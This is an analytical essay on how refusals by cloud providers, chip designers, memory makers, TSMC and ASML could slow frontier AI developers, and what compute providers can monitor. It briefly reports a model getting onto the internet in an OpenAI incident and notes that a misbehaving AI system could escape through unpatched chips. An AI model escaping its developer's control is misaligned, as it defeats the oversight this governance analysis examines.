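Anthropic's new contracts have made it harder to correct through its cloud providers. The number of companies that would have to refuse to supply it has risen from two to at least seven: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, Broadcom, Nscale and Lambda. Broadcom counts because it leases finished hardware to Anthropic. Some of these suppliers have yet to deliver most of what they promised, so for now fewer refusals would cut off nearly all of Anthropic's computing power. Once they deliver, cutting off both OpenAI and Anthropic would take refusals from nine companies, since the two share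 Microsoft and Amazon. Cutting off all five developers would take ten.

Anthropic signed these contracts because it was short of compute and wanted to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell it compute while developing competing AI models. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, other companies provide the land, power and day-to-day operation of a data centre, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity. These steps protect Anthropic from a supplier's commercial pressure but, although this wasn't their purpose, they also protect it from a supplier's refusal on safety grounds.

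The counts cover only existing suppliers. If all four of OpenAI's main suppliers refused, OpenAI could approach dozens of neoclouds, so keeping it cut off would require far more companies to refuse, or at least to have no machines available.

### Counting further up the chain

Fewer chip designers would have to refuse. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia supplied most of the compute at every large US owner except Google. Nvidia alone could therefore cut off most of the supply of new chips to OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI.

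Google depends on two outside chip designers. It buys some chips from Nvidia and relies on Broadcom to help design its TPUs. If Broadcom stopped work and Google could not find another partner, production of new TPUs would stop too. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) points out that Broadcom is involved in two parts of Anthropic's supply. It leases one group of TPUs to Anthropic and helps design the hardware behind Google's cloud. These are separate contracts with separate companies, but a refusal by Broadcom could interrupt new deliveries under both.

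Anthropic is harder to stop at the chip-design layer than the other four developers. It trains and runs its Claude models on Trainium, TPU and Nvidia chips, and has written software that spreads work across them. To cut off its supply of new chips, three designers would have to refuse: Nvidia, Amazon and either Google or Broadcom. AMD will become a fourth in 2027. Refusals by the same companies would also stop most new chips for all five developers, apart from any that the developers design with other partners.

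To stop the production of accelerators completely, all three large makers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) would have to refuse. Anthropic named all three in its S-1 and told investors that their expansion might not keep up with demand, especially if large customers reserve capacity in advance. If SK Hynix alone refused, about half the memory supply would be lost. The other two probably could not replace much of it for some time, because the market is tight.

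At the foundry level, only one supplier, TSMC, would have to refuse. Anthropic said in its filing that most of the world's most advanced chip-making capacity is in Taiwan, mainly at TSMC, and that its business would suffer if anything delayed or limited deliveries from there, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic warns TSMC disruptions could hit AI chip supply, threaten business*. It also disclosed that TSMC has at times been unable to meet all demand, leaving Anthropic short of chips. It said efforts to build enough capacity elsewhere are at an early stage and may not reduce the risk much in the foreseeable future.

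An S-1 can show that a company depends on a supplier, but it is a poor guide to how much, because companies list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves if shareholders sue later. In this case, other evidence supports the filing. All four designers whose chips Anthropic has ordered depend on TSMC, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in UDN's *AI巨頭Anthropic上市文件點名台灣*.

Anthropic's warning is mostly about events in Taiwan, and lists war, blockade, natural disasters, and failures of the power or water supply. Correction depends on TSMC's decisions as a company, wherever its factories are. TSMC has committed $265 billion to factories in Arizona, which would help if a blockade closed Taiwan's ports, but it would still decide whether to accept an order for those factories. Anthropic could therefore become much less vulnerable to events in Taiwan without any change in the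 number of companies that would have to refuse.

ASML alone could also block all five developers, though only by limiting the growth of chip production. Chip production depends on both TSMC and ASML, so either could act without the other. The next table shows how many companies would have to refuse together at each layer in late 2026. It counts a developer's parent company as a supplier where the parent supplies the developer.

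| Layer | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | SpaceXAI | All five | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers and other chip owners | 4 | 7 or more | 2, including Google | 3, including Meta | 1, SpaceX itself | 10 or more | Installed and new compute |
| Chip designers | 1 | 3; 4 from 2027 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3; 4 from 2027 | Most new chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | New accelerators |
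| Leading-edge foundry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | New accelerators |
| EUV lithography | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Growth in chip production |

Working through suppliers rather than developers means persuading far fewer companies, but only at the foundry and lithography layers. At the cloud layer, the only one where a refusal takes away compute that developers already have, more companies would have to refuse than there are frontier developers.

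### What a partial refusal would do

One or two suppliers are more likely to refuse than a whole blocking set. If a supplier that provides a share *s* of a developer's compute stops, the remaining suppliers, which provide 1 − *s*, have to increase their supply by *s*/(1 − *s*) to make up the loss. A supplier with a 10 per cent share is fairly easy to replace, because the others need to provide only 11 per cent more. If the supplier's share is 50 per cent, the others have to double their supply.

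Nobody has published each supplier's share of Anthropic's compute, but payments give a rough idea. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. It spreads the cost of each deal evenly over its term, except for the SpaceX deal, which it counts at the full rate of $3.1 billion a month. The shares below use the same method.

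| Who refuses | Payments per year | Share of the five deals | Increase needed from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $37bn | 36% | 57% |
| Broadcom | $32bn | 31% | 46% |
| Google | $16bn | 15% | 18% |
| Amazon | $11bn | 11% | 12% |
| Microsoft | $7bn | 7% | 7% |
| Google and Broadcom together | $48bn | 47% | 87% |

These percentages are shares of spending, and a dollar buys more compute from some suppliers than from others. SpaceX's price includes a working data centre with power, whereas Broadcom leases out only equipment, so Broadcom's share of the compute is probably larger than its share of the spending. All the shares would be somewhat smaller if the calculation included Nscale, Lambda, AMD and the contracts that Anthropic hasn't described.

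Even so, the order is surprising. Amazon has been one of Anthropic's main suppliers for years, but at full delivery Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon are less than a third of those to SpaceX, though Anthropic may spend more than the minimum with Amazon. SpaceX began supplying Anthropic only in 2026, yet it could do the most damage by leaving and can leave most easily. Anthropic can leave just as easily, so it may have replaced much of SpaceX's capacity before SpaceX considers refusing.

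How much compute the other suppliers could replace depends on how quickly Anthropic needs it. When demand exceeded its contracted capacity in 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion worth of short-term compute, nearly as much as its compute bill for the second quarter ($5.6 billion). The purchase may cover more than a quarter, and Anthropic said that such compute costs much more than its long contracts. But the company could evidently find a lot of chips at short notice if it paid enough. In the Colossus 1 deal, a single willing owner also provided over 220,000 chips. If each was at least as fast as an H100, together they were equivalent to at least 18 per cent of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

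At the end of 2025, on Epoch's central estimate, about 10 million H100-equivalents were running for users other than the five developers, and Anthropic was using 1.2 million in total. Anthropic could in principle have replaced all of its computing capacity by taking over about an eighth of what those other users had.

A developer can't replace a lost supplier in a week. Anthropic normally books most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and RTTNews reports that it has struggled to get enough from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as they come to see it as a competitor. Anthropic also acknowledges in its filing that if a major data centre failed, the remaining ones might not easily absorb the work, according to UDN's *Anthropic上市文件近百頁談風險*. This suggests that losing a 7 per cent supplier would be an expensive nuisance, while losing SpaceX or Broadcom would leave a substantial gap in its compute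 for months, possibly for more than a year.

OpenAI can move from one cloud to another without rewriting much software, because most of its compute runs on Nvidia chips. But if Microsoft provides close to 81 per cent of its compute, the other suppliers would have to provide more than five times as much as they do now to replace it, so OpenAI could not simply turn to Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon. Google DeepMind would lose little if SpaceX withdrew the 110,000 chips it rents to Google, which had about 5 million H100-equivalents of its own even before the rental began.

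A refusal aimed at one developer also tends to free up chips that the developer can rent from another provider. If Microsoft stopped serving OpenAI, it would still own the machines and would want another customer for them. Suppose a bank rented them and gave up the chips it had been renting from CoreWeave. CoreWeave could then rent those chips to OpenAI, which would recover part of its compute without anyone breaking the boycott. To prevent this, Microsoft would have to leave the machines idle, at great expense, or the other cloud providers would have to refuse OpenAI as well.

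If Nvidia refused to sell to anyone, other chip designers could eventually replace much of the lost compute. Nvidia would stop ordering from TSMC, which could then offer the freed production capacity to AMD, Broadcom or Amazon. Changing over the production lines would take time, and developers would have to adapt their software. If TSMC itself cut production, chip designers would have no comparable manufacturing capacity to turn to.

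Finally, the developer decides what to give up when compute runs short. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent at most 27 per cent of its compute budget on serving paying customers and at most 7 per cent on free access, which left at least 66 per cent for training, research and internal use. It treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". If it lost SpaceX's 36 per cent share and kept serving all its users, it would have 30 per cent of the original budget left for training and research, less than half of what it had before. It could instead keep 64 of the original 66 per cent for that work, but it would have to shut out its customers and lose nearly all its revenue. Most companies would choose something in between. A supplier could therefore withdraw a third of Anthropic's compute to stop one dangerous training run, and Anthropic could keep the run going by cutting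 service to customers.

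## What can a cloud provider see and stop?

A supplier does not have to withdraw a large share of a developer's compute if it can find the dangerous training run and switch off only the chips used for it. Only a cloud provider could try this, because it still controls the chips while the developer uses them.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should use cloud providers much as they use banks to fight money laundering. Banks must check who their customers are, keep records, report suspicious transactions and sometimes freeze accounts. The paper proposes four roles for cloud providers and assesses how feasible each was in 2024.

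| Role | What the provider does | Feasible in 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models and data from theft, for example with guards, firewalls and access controls | Yes against opportunistic thieves, no against state-backed hackers |
| Record keeper | Keeps records of who used how much compute, and when | Yes; providers already do much of this |
| Verifier | Checks who the customer is and whether its activity matches what it has declared | Probably, for identity, amount of compute and broad type of work; not for details such as the training data |
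| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off compute when a customer breaks the rules | Yes for a whole account, no for a single model |

Record keeping can help investigators find out who trained a system that failed, but correcting a problem before an accident depends more on the verifier and enforcer roles.

A cloud provider's enforcement powers are rather crude. It can close an account, slow a customer down, or withhold some chips until the customer explains what it is doing. But to stop a particular model, the provider would need to know where that model was running, which in 2024 meant looking at the customer's code or data. It could switch off the cluster where it thought the model was being trained, but a developer with a saved copy of the partly trained model could resume training elsewhere.

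### What billing data can reveal

Cloud providers generally promise not to look at their customers' code and data. But to bill each customer, they have to know how many chips it rents and for how long. Heim and colleagues start from those records and add technical data that many providers already collect to keep their machines working properly.

1. **How much compute could the customer have used?** The provider multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the rental time and the utilisation (the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice). The result is an upper limit on the size of any one job.
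2. **How much did it actually use?** Counters on the chips record how many instructions they have carried out. Power consumption and memory traffic give rougher estimates.
3. **What kind of work was it?** The same chips could do one huge training run or several small ones, or they could serve a finished model to the public. The paper expected a frontier training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet.
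4. **Does this match what the customer said?** The provider compares its estimate with the customer's declaration and asks questions if they disagree.

The paper illustrates the first step with a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which a US executive order of 2023 required developers to report. It says that a customer would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, at 34 per cent utilisation. That seems too many. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the calculation is:

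60,000 × 989 trillion × 0.34 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶

About 38,000 chips would have been enough. Very few customers rent that many, so a provider could use its billing records alone to list the few worth checking.

But providers can now learn little about the largest developers from this upper limit. At the same utilisation, the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about two days. OpenAI would exceed the threshold constantly, whether it was training one very large model or running thousands of unrelated jobs. To find an individual run, its providers would have to rely on the third step, for which the evidence is weaker.

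Heim and colleagues cite Weiss and colleagues (2022), who trained classifiers to tell ten types of AI model apart using technical data from a collection of over 3,000 computing jobs. The classifiers were 95 per cent accurate. However, researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers' jobs are likely to be messier. Recognising a frontier training run is also a different task from telling ten types of model apart.

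Even 95 per cent accuracy could be too low. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are frontier training runs, and its classifier mislabels 5 per cent of each kind. It would flag nine or ten of the real runs, along with about 50 other jobs. The provider could reasonably ask about 60 customers for an explanation, but not cut them all off. This is why the paper combines automatic classification with customer declarations and follow-up questions.

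### Checking who the customer is

A provider cannot tell from technical data who is behind an account. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes identity checks similar to those banks carry out. A provider would have to verify the customer's legal name, registration, directors and senior managers. It would also have to identify the beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least 25 per cent of it. The customer would explain in general terms what it wanted the compute for.

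These checks would apply only to very large customers. The suggested starting threshold is the amount of compute used to train models like GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were among the most capable in 2023. Training GPT-4 cost about $50 million by the proposal's estimate, so almost no cloud customers would be affected. A provider would get a warning when a customer reached 50 per cent of the threshold and another at 80 per cent. If the customer reached the threshold without completing the checks, the provider would cut off its access.

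The provider would keep most of this information to itself. It would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile, for example because it was on a US sanctions or export-control list, had strong links to a country of concern, or could not explain where its money came from. A request for much more compute than developers typically use for their most advanced models could also trigger a report.

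That last trigger is the most useful for correcting frontier AI development, since the others are about who the customer is, and developers like OpenAI and Anthropic are already well known. Identity checks would be more useful for finding a developer that nobody had heard of, or one hiding behind a shell company.

Egan and Heim also point out that identity checks need enforcement. US regulators did not enforce bank reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. A cloud provider with a contract worth tens of billions of dollars would presumably need the threat of a much larger penalty to comply.

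### What became law

The United States adopted part of this proposal and then dropped most of it. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, as a defence against hackers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 went further in three ways:

- Developers had to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and share the results of their safety tests.
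- Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where they were and how powerful they were. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s.
- Cloud providers were to report foreign customers that trained large models with potential for malicious use.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required cloud providers to report foreign training runs and to carry out the 2021 order's identity checks on all foreign customers, however small. Heim and colleagues wanted to exempt small customers but include American developers, whose models could also be dangerous. They also noted that the order gave the government no power to make a provider stop a training run on the grounds that the model might be dangerous.

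Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the cloud rule. The department lost its basis for requiring reports on AI training, but it kept its authority over identity checks because Trump's own 2021 order remained in force.

Since then, US policy on clouds has been mainly about China. Export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, but those companies could still rent restricted chips in a third country. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 for a bill to close this gap, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, regulate remote access to controlled chips. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports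 that the Senate had not passed it by 17 November. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Without waiting for the bill, BIS announced a rule on remote access on 15 November that took effect four days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide a large amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The threshold is computing power equal to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch. Data centres that already provide that much to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

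The rule brings back a form of know-your-customer check. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and their owners. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping.

One exception depends on what the chips are used for. No licence is necessary if the data centre provides the compute only for a commercial recommender system that doesn't generate new content, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. A data centre that relies on this exception needs some way of telling exempt work from other work, which is the sort of classification that Heim and colleagues describe.

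The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to say that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported the bill to widen its powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS can impose all of the rule without a new law.

Even if the rule survives, it does little to help correct the five frontier developers, which are all American or have American parent companies. Neither the 2024 proposal nor the 2026 rule required cloud providers to report on an American company's training runs.

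### A large run is not necessarily a dangerous one

Two customers could each rent 50,000 chips for three months and receive identical bills, even if one was training a model to forecast the weather and the other was training a model that would be very good at breaking into computers. A classifier might detect that the models have different structures, but not what either would be capable of.

Heim and colleagues use size as a first filter because they expect new capabilities and risks to appear first in the models that take the most compute. That justifies examining a large run more closely but hardly justifies stopping it. A size filter also misses some dangerous models. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some small, specialised models have already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons, and that better algorithms may let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute.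 The compute threshold would then have to fall, leaving the provider with more harmless runs to sort through.

Under the proposal, before releasing enough chips for a large run, the provider could ask for proof that the developer had notified the government or had the necessary approval. It wouldn't have to decide which models are dangerous. This seems much more workable, because a provider is far better at checking a document than at evaluating a model, but somebody else then has to evaluate the model. Executive Order 14110 required developers to notify the government but not to get permission, so a provider enforcing it would have had no grounds to stop a properly reported run.

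A provider might eventually be able to check more than a customer's paperwork. With "confidential computing", a protected area of a chip runs the customer's code out of the provider's sight and can certify specific facts about it. For example, a developer could prove, without revealing its model, that it had run a certain safety test and got a certain result, though the certificate would be only as informative as the test. As of 2024, nobody had fully proven these techniques in ordinary commercial use.

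OpenAI's September incident, when a model got onto the internet, would have been hard for a provider to catch. Providers record traffic leaving their clusters, but OpenAI's provider would have had to know which connections OpenAI had allowed and then notice what may have been a tiny amount of unauthorised traffic.

### Where the provider's view is limited

Customer confidentiality is the most obvious obstacle. Heim and colleagues reply that a provider can estimate the size and type of a job without reading any code or data, and that privacy laws protect individuals more strictly than companies. Providers would also share the records only if they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. I find this fairly convincing for job size, since providers already need that information for billing.

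It is less convincing for the detailed technical data. The paper concedes that some of it could expose details of the customer's data. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic, and would presumably like to know when it starts a large training run and how efficiently it uses its chips. Anthropic would have good reason to resist closer monitoring by these companies even if it had nothing dangerous to hide.

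Developers that own their data centres are a bigger problem. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI mostly supply their own compute, and together they accounted for about 52 per cent of the five developers' compute at the end of 2025. Google can see what DeepMind is doing, but it has little reason to report it.

The proposal would apply the same rules to these companies, so that Google could not escape them by calling DeepMind an internal user. Because a company might cover for itself, the proposal also includes whistleblower protections, licences for data-centre operators, and government inspections. These measures might work, but inspecting Google to find out what Google is doing means regulating the developer directly, so going through the cloud layer saves no effort in that case.

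Even a company that rents out hardware can't always see how it is used. Broadcom leases TPUs to Anthropic for a fixed term, so it has no need to count chip-hours for billing. If someone else runs the data centre, Broadcom presumably sees much less than a conventional cloud provider would. As developers take more control of their own infrastructure, fewer outsiders hold the records that this proposal depends on.

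A developer may also split its work among several providers so that none of them sees all of it. Heim and colleagues think it would be hard to avoid reporting a large training run this way. They expect each generation of frontier models to need about ten times as much compute as the last. If the reporting threshold is just above the compute used for the current generation, a developer would have to split a next-generation training run among more than ten providers to keep each share below it. Few companies have that much capacity, and splitting the run would make training slower and more expensive. They also suggest that providers track how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total, and share information with each other, though competition law may restrict such sharing.

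The argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Anthropic already divides its work among many suppliers for ordinary commercial reasons, and no supplier alone can add up its total compute or compare all of its activities with what it has declared. A regulator could do both if every supplier sent it records in the same format. Cloud providers would be useful in this role, though the regulator could also ask the developer for its own records.

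More compute may go into running models after training. Egan and Heim leave this use of compute out of their scheme. Heim and colleagues include it because it gives a rough idea of how many copies of a model are running and how fast. A sudden increase could give a provider reason to ask questions, but it would not show whether the copies were doing harmless work or, for example, attacking a power grid.

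Training a model has also become harder to distinguish from running one. Reinforcement learning involves running the model through many attempts at a task, so part of a training run can look like a model serving customers. If the tasks involve browsing the web, the run will also produce more internet traffic than Heim and colleagues expected from training. They did foresee, though, that training methods would change and that providers would have to keep updating their classifiers.

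Serving users still took a minority of Anthropic's compute budget in early 2026, so a scheme aimed at training would have covered an important part of its work. If the share used for serving grows, providers will more often have to deal with models already in use. A provider that cannot stop a single model would then have to either leave it running or cut off the developer's other services too.

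## How quickly would a halt in chip supply slow frontier AI?

If chip designers, TSMC or ASML stop supplying their customers, the chips already installed keep running, so a halt slows developers only relative to the growth they would otherwise have had.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If that growth continued, the stock would be 3 times its starting size after one year and 9 times after two. (At a growth rate of 3.3 times a year, the figures would be 3.3 and about 11.) If chip deliveries stopped and no chips wore out, the stock would stay the same size. A two-year halt would thus leave the world with about a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have had.

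If supply halted, developers could still do a great deal with the chips they already had. At 34 per cent utilisation, OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 could carry out 10²⁸ operations in about 200 days, if OpenAI used it for nothing else. That is a hundred times the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order. A halt could prevent training runs that need chips due in 2027 or 2028, but it would do little to stop a dangerous run that needs only existing chips.

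### From the halt to the data centre

The delays are longest at the start of the supply chain. A new leading-edge chip factory usually takes years to build. Even in a finished factory, engineers need months to install and test an EUV machine before it can print chips for sale. Processing a wafer then takes hundreds of steps and roughly three to four months for the most advanced chips. Packaging and testing can add another month or two.

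The final step, from delivery to a working data centre, has become shorter. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 this was down to "within weeks", according to Epoch AI. But data centres in the United States can wait years for a grid connection, notes Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a think tank. Any chips sitting in a warehouse for lack of power would still come into use after a halt.

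How quickly a halt slows frontier AI depends heavily on which company stops. Suppose the compute in operation is tripling each year, and that it takes five months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged accelerator and three more to get the accelerator running. If TSMC stopped starting new wafers, the chips already on their way would keep compute growing for eight months, to 3^(8/12), or about 2.1 times its starting level. If the chip designers stopped deliveries instead, compute would grow for only three months and level off at 3^(3/12), or about 1.3 times its starting level.

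| What stops | Compute in operation after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| ASML sells no new machines, and TSMC starts AI chips at a constant rate | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| TSMC starts no new AI chips but finishes those in progress | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| All chip designers stop deliveries | 1.3 | 1.3 |

These are illustrations rather than forecasts, but the order would be the same with other plausible delays. TSMC could act faster than the table shows by withholding finished wafers, although the customers who ordered them would presumably object.

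The ASML row probably exaggerates the effect of a halt, because it assumes that TSMC's production of AI chips stops growing the same day. TSMC could still install machines it had already received, switch some capacity from phone processors to AI chips, and make better chips on the same machines. Even if it did none of this, a refusal by ASML would have little effect in the first year, because a constant flow of chips still adds to the stock. For the same reason, Epoch AI expects that compute could keep growing for years even if spending on it levelled off.

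ASML might have more immediate influence through maintenance, because chip factories rely on it to service the machines they already have. US lawmakers have considered using this reliance against China. The MATCH Act, one of three chip bills before Congress in December 2026, would originally have banned companies like ASML from servicing some of the machines they had already sold there. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the current version would instead require them to get US permission. If ASML withdrew its engineers from TSMC, production would eventually fall, but how soon would depend on TSMC's own staff and its stock of spare parts.

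### What developers could do without new chips

During a halt, developers could still get more out of the chips they had, because better algorithms and training methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Estimates of how quickly this happens vary widely. If developers can do two to four times as much with the same chips each year, and the number of chips normally triples, then "effective compute" normally grows sixfold to twelvefold a year. Under a halt, it would grow only twofold to fourfold. By this measure, a year without new chips would bring as much progress as roughly five to seven months of normal growth.

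A halt in chip supply could either slow or speed up progress in algorithms. Researchers test new algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute, so a shortage could slow the search for better methods. But a developer that cannot buy more chips has a stronger reason to put its best people on efficiency.

Developers could also take over chips that others are using. The five leading developers used only about 38 per cent of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's central estimate. If they somehow took over all the rest, they would have about 2.6 times as much. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate an increase of this size takes about eight months. Taking over half of the rest would equal about five months of growth.

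Many of the remaining chips run profitable services, and their owners would want a high price for them. But the leading developers can bid high. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A general halt might therefore hurt universities and smaller companies first, as rents rose and they lost their chips to the developers that the halt was meant to slow.

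AI developers may not always be able to soften a halt in chip supply by outbidding other users for existing compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started at 20 per cent and their compute grew a third faster than the world's, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. After that, a halt would slow them much sooner, because there would be few other users left to outbid. But waiting until then to halt supply would be a poor plan, because they would also have far more installed compute.

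### Ageing chips and missing updates

Chips eventually fail or become too expensive to run, and during a halt nobody could replace them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not explicitly account for retired chips in its estimate of the total stock. Its stated reasons are that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though exactly how long is controversial, and that old chips are a small part of a fast-growing total. During a halt the total would stop growing, so retirements would start to matter.

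Chip failures would not matter much at first, because most of the stock is young. If the stock has been tripling every year, two-thirds of the compute is less than a year old and eight-ninths is less than two years old. If every chip lasted exactly five years, 96 per cent of the compute would still be working two years into a halt, 89 per cent after three years, 67 per cent after four, and none after five. Real chips don't all fail at the same age, and early failures would make the decline more gradual. If 5 per cent broke each year, about 90 per cent would remain after two years.

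A chip designer could make a halt take effect a little faster by also withdrawing support. Nvidia supplies diagnostics, bug fixes and security patches for its chips, but installed software usually keeps working without updates, and large developers have engineers who could fix some problems themselves. The most serious effect might be weaker security, which would undermine the purpose of the halt. Without Nvidia's patches, it would be easier for outsiders to steal a developer's models or for a misbehaving AI system to escape.

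### Who gets the chips when there aren't enough?

Halting all chip supply would affect every AI user in the world, including hospitals and weather forecasters, so suppliers might prefer to withhold chips only from the developer causing concern. A shortage makes this easier because a supplier that cannot fill all its orders has to decide who waits, and it could move one customer down the queue without announcing a refusal. CEPA describes shortages at every stage, including chip factories, packaging, memory and power. But much of the available supply goes to customers who signed contracts early, and a supplier might have to break some of those contracts to reorder the queue.

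TSMC and the memory makers mostly choose between chip designers, not between developers. TSMC could make fewer TPUs, which would hurt Google DeepMind but also Anthropic. It could not single out OpenAI, because OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI all use mainly Nvidia chips. The same is true of packaging and memory, because a memory stack built into an Nvidia accelerator could end up with any of Nvidia's customers.

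Nvidia can refuse to sell to a particular customer. In June 2025 its general counsel put Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, on a "no sell" list, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that some of Nvidia's inspections of shipments had been blocked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, though both Nvidia and the Justice Department were still investigating.

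*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US government put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it, on 23 November 2026. Nvidia had acted about 17 months earlier. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes suppliers could act on their own suspicions, although Megaspeed was far less important to Nvidia's business than OpenAI or Microsoft is.

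Nvidia can also stop shipments to whole countries. In late November 2026, Dell, Supermicro and other server makers told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, which relies on three unnamed sources. This was less than two weeks after the US rule on remote access took effect. The halt may be temporary, but it quickly affected projects still waiting for chips. Some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million in credit for a data centre that planned to serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The halt also applied to buyers with no ties to Chinese developers.

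Huang's testimony also shows why refusing a named customer may not work. Asked how chips had reached China, he said, "It's somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". A frontier developer wouldn't need to smuggle chips, because it could rent them. To keep new Nvidia chips away from OpenAI, Nvidia would have to make every cloud provider promise not to rent them to OpenAI, and then check whether they kept the promise.

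A law could instead decide who gets chips first. The Gain AI Act would have given American companies the chance to buy AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Eastland reports that Congress dropped it from the 2025 defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it. A similar law could in principle give priority to developers that met certain safety standards, which Congress would have to define.

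### How a chip can report its location

Chip designers could keep some influence over chips after selling them if the chips reported back. The method closest to widespread use is location verification, which its supporters want mainly as a defence against smuggling. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a trusted "landmark" server at a known place that sends a signal to a chip. The chip replies with a cryptographic signature that proves which chip it is, and the server measures how long the reply took.

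Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server signals a chip and gets a reply *t* milliseconds later, the chip is at most 100*t* kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. For example, if a server in Singapore gets a reply in 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres, which is consistent with a data centre in southern Malaysia. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay the reply to make a chip seem further away, but could not make it seem closer.

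Nvidia's version is part of its Fleet Intelligence program. When Nvidia described the software in December 2025, installation was optional. The software reported a chip's temperature, power use and errors, but could not change how the chip operated. An Nvidia official said it could also estimate a chip's location from communication delays, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia planned to offer the location feature on its Blackwell chips first and was exploring support for older ones. The program became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

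On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make its Fleet Intelligence program compulsory for some neoclouds outside the United States and would visit customers after delivery to check that the chips were where they should be. The program already covered more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is less than 2 per cent of the roughly 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had shipped by October 2025. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has not said what it would do to a customer that failed to comply.

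### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks on exported chips. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, Eastland reports, citing unnamed sources. The Act had not become law by then, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

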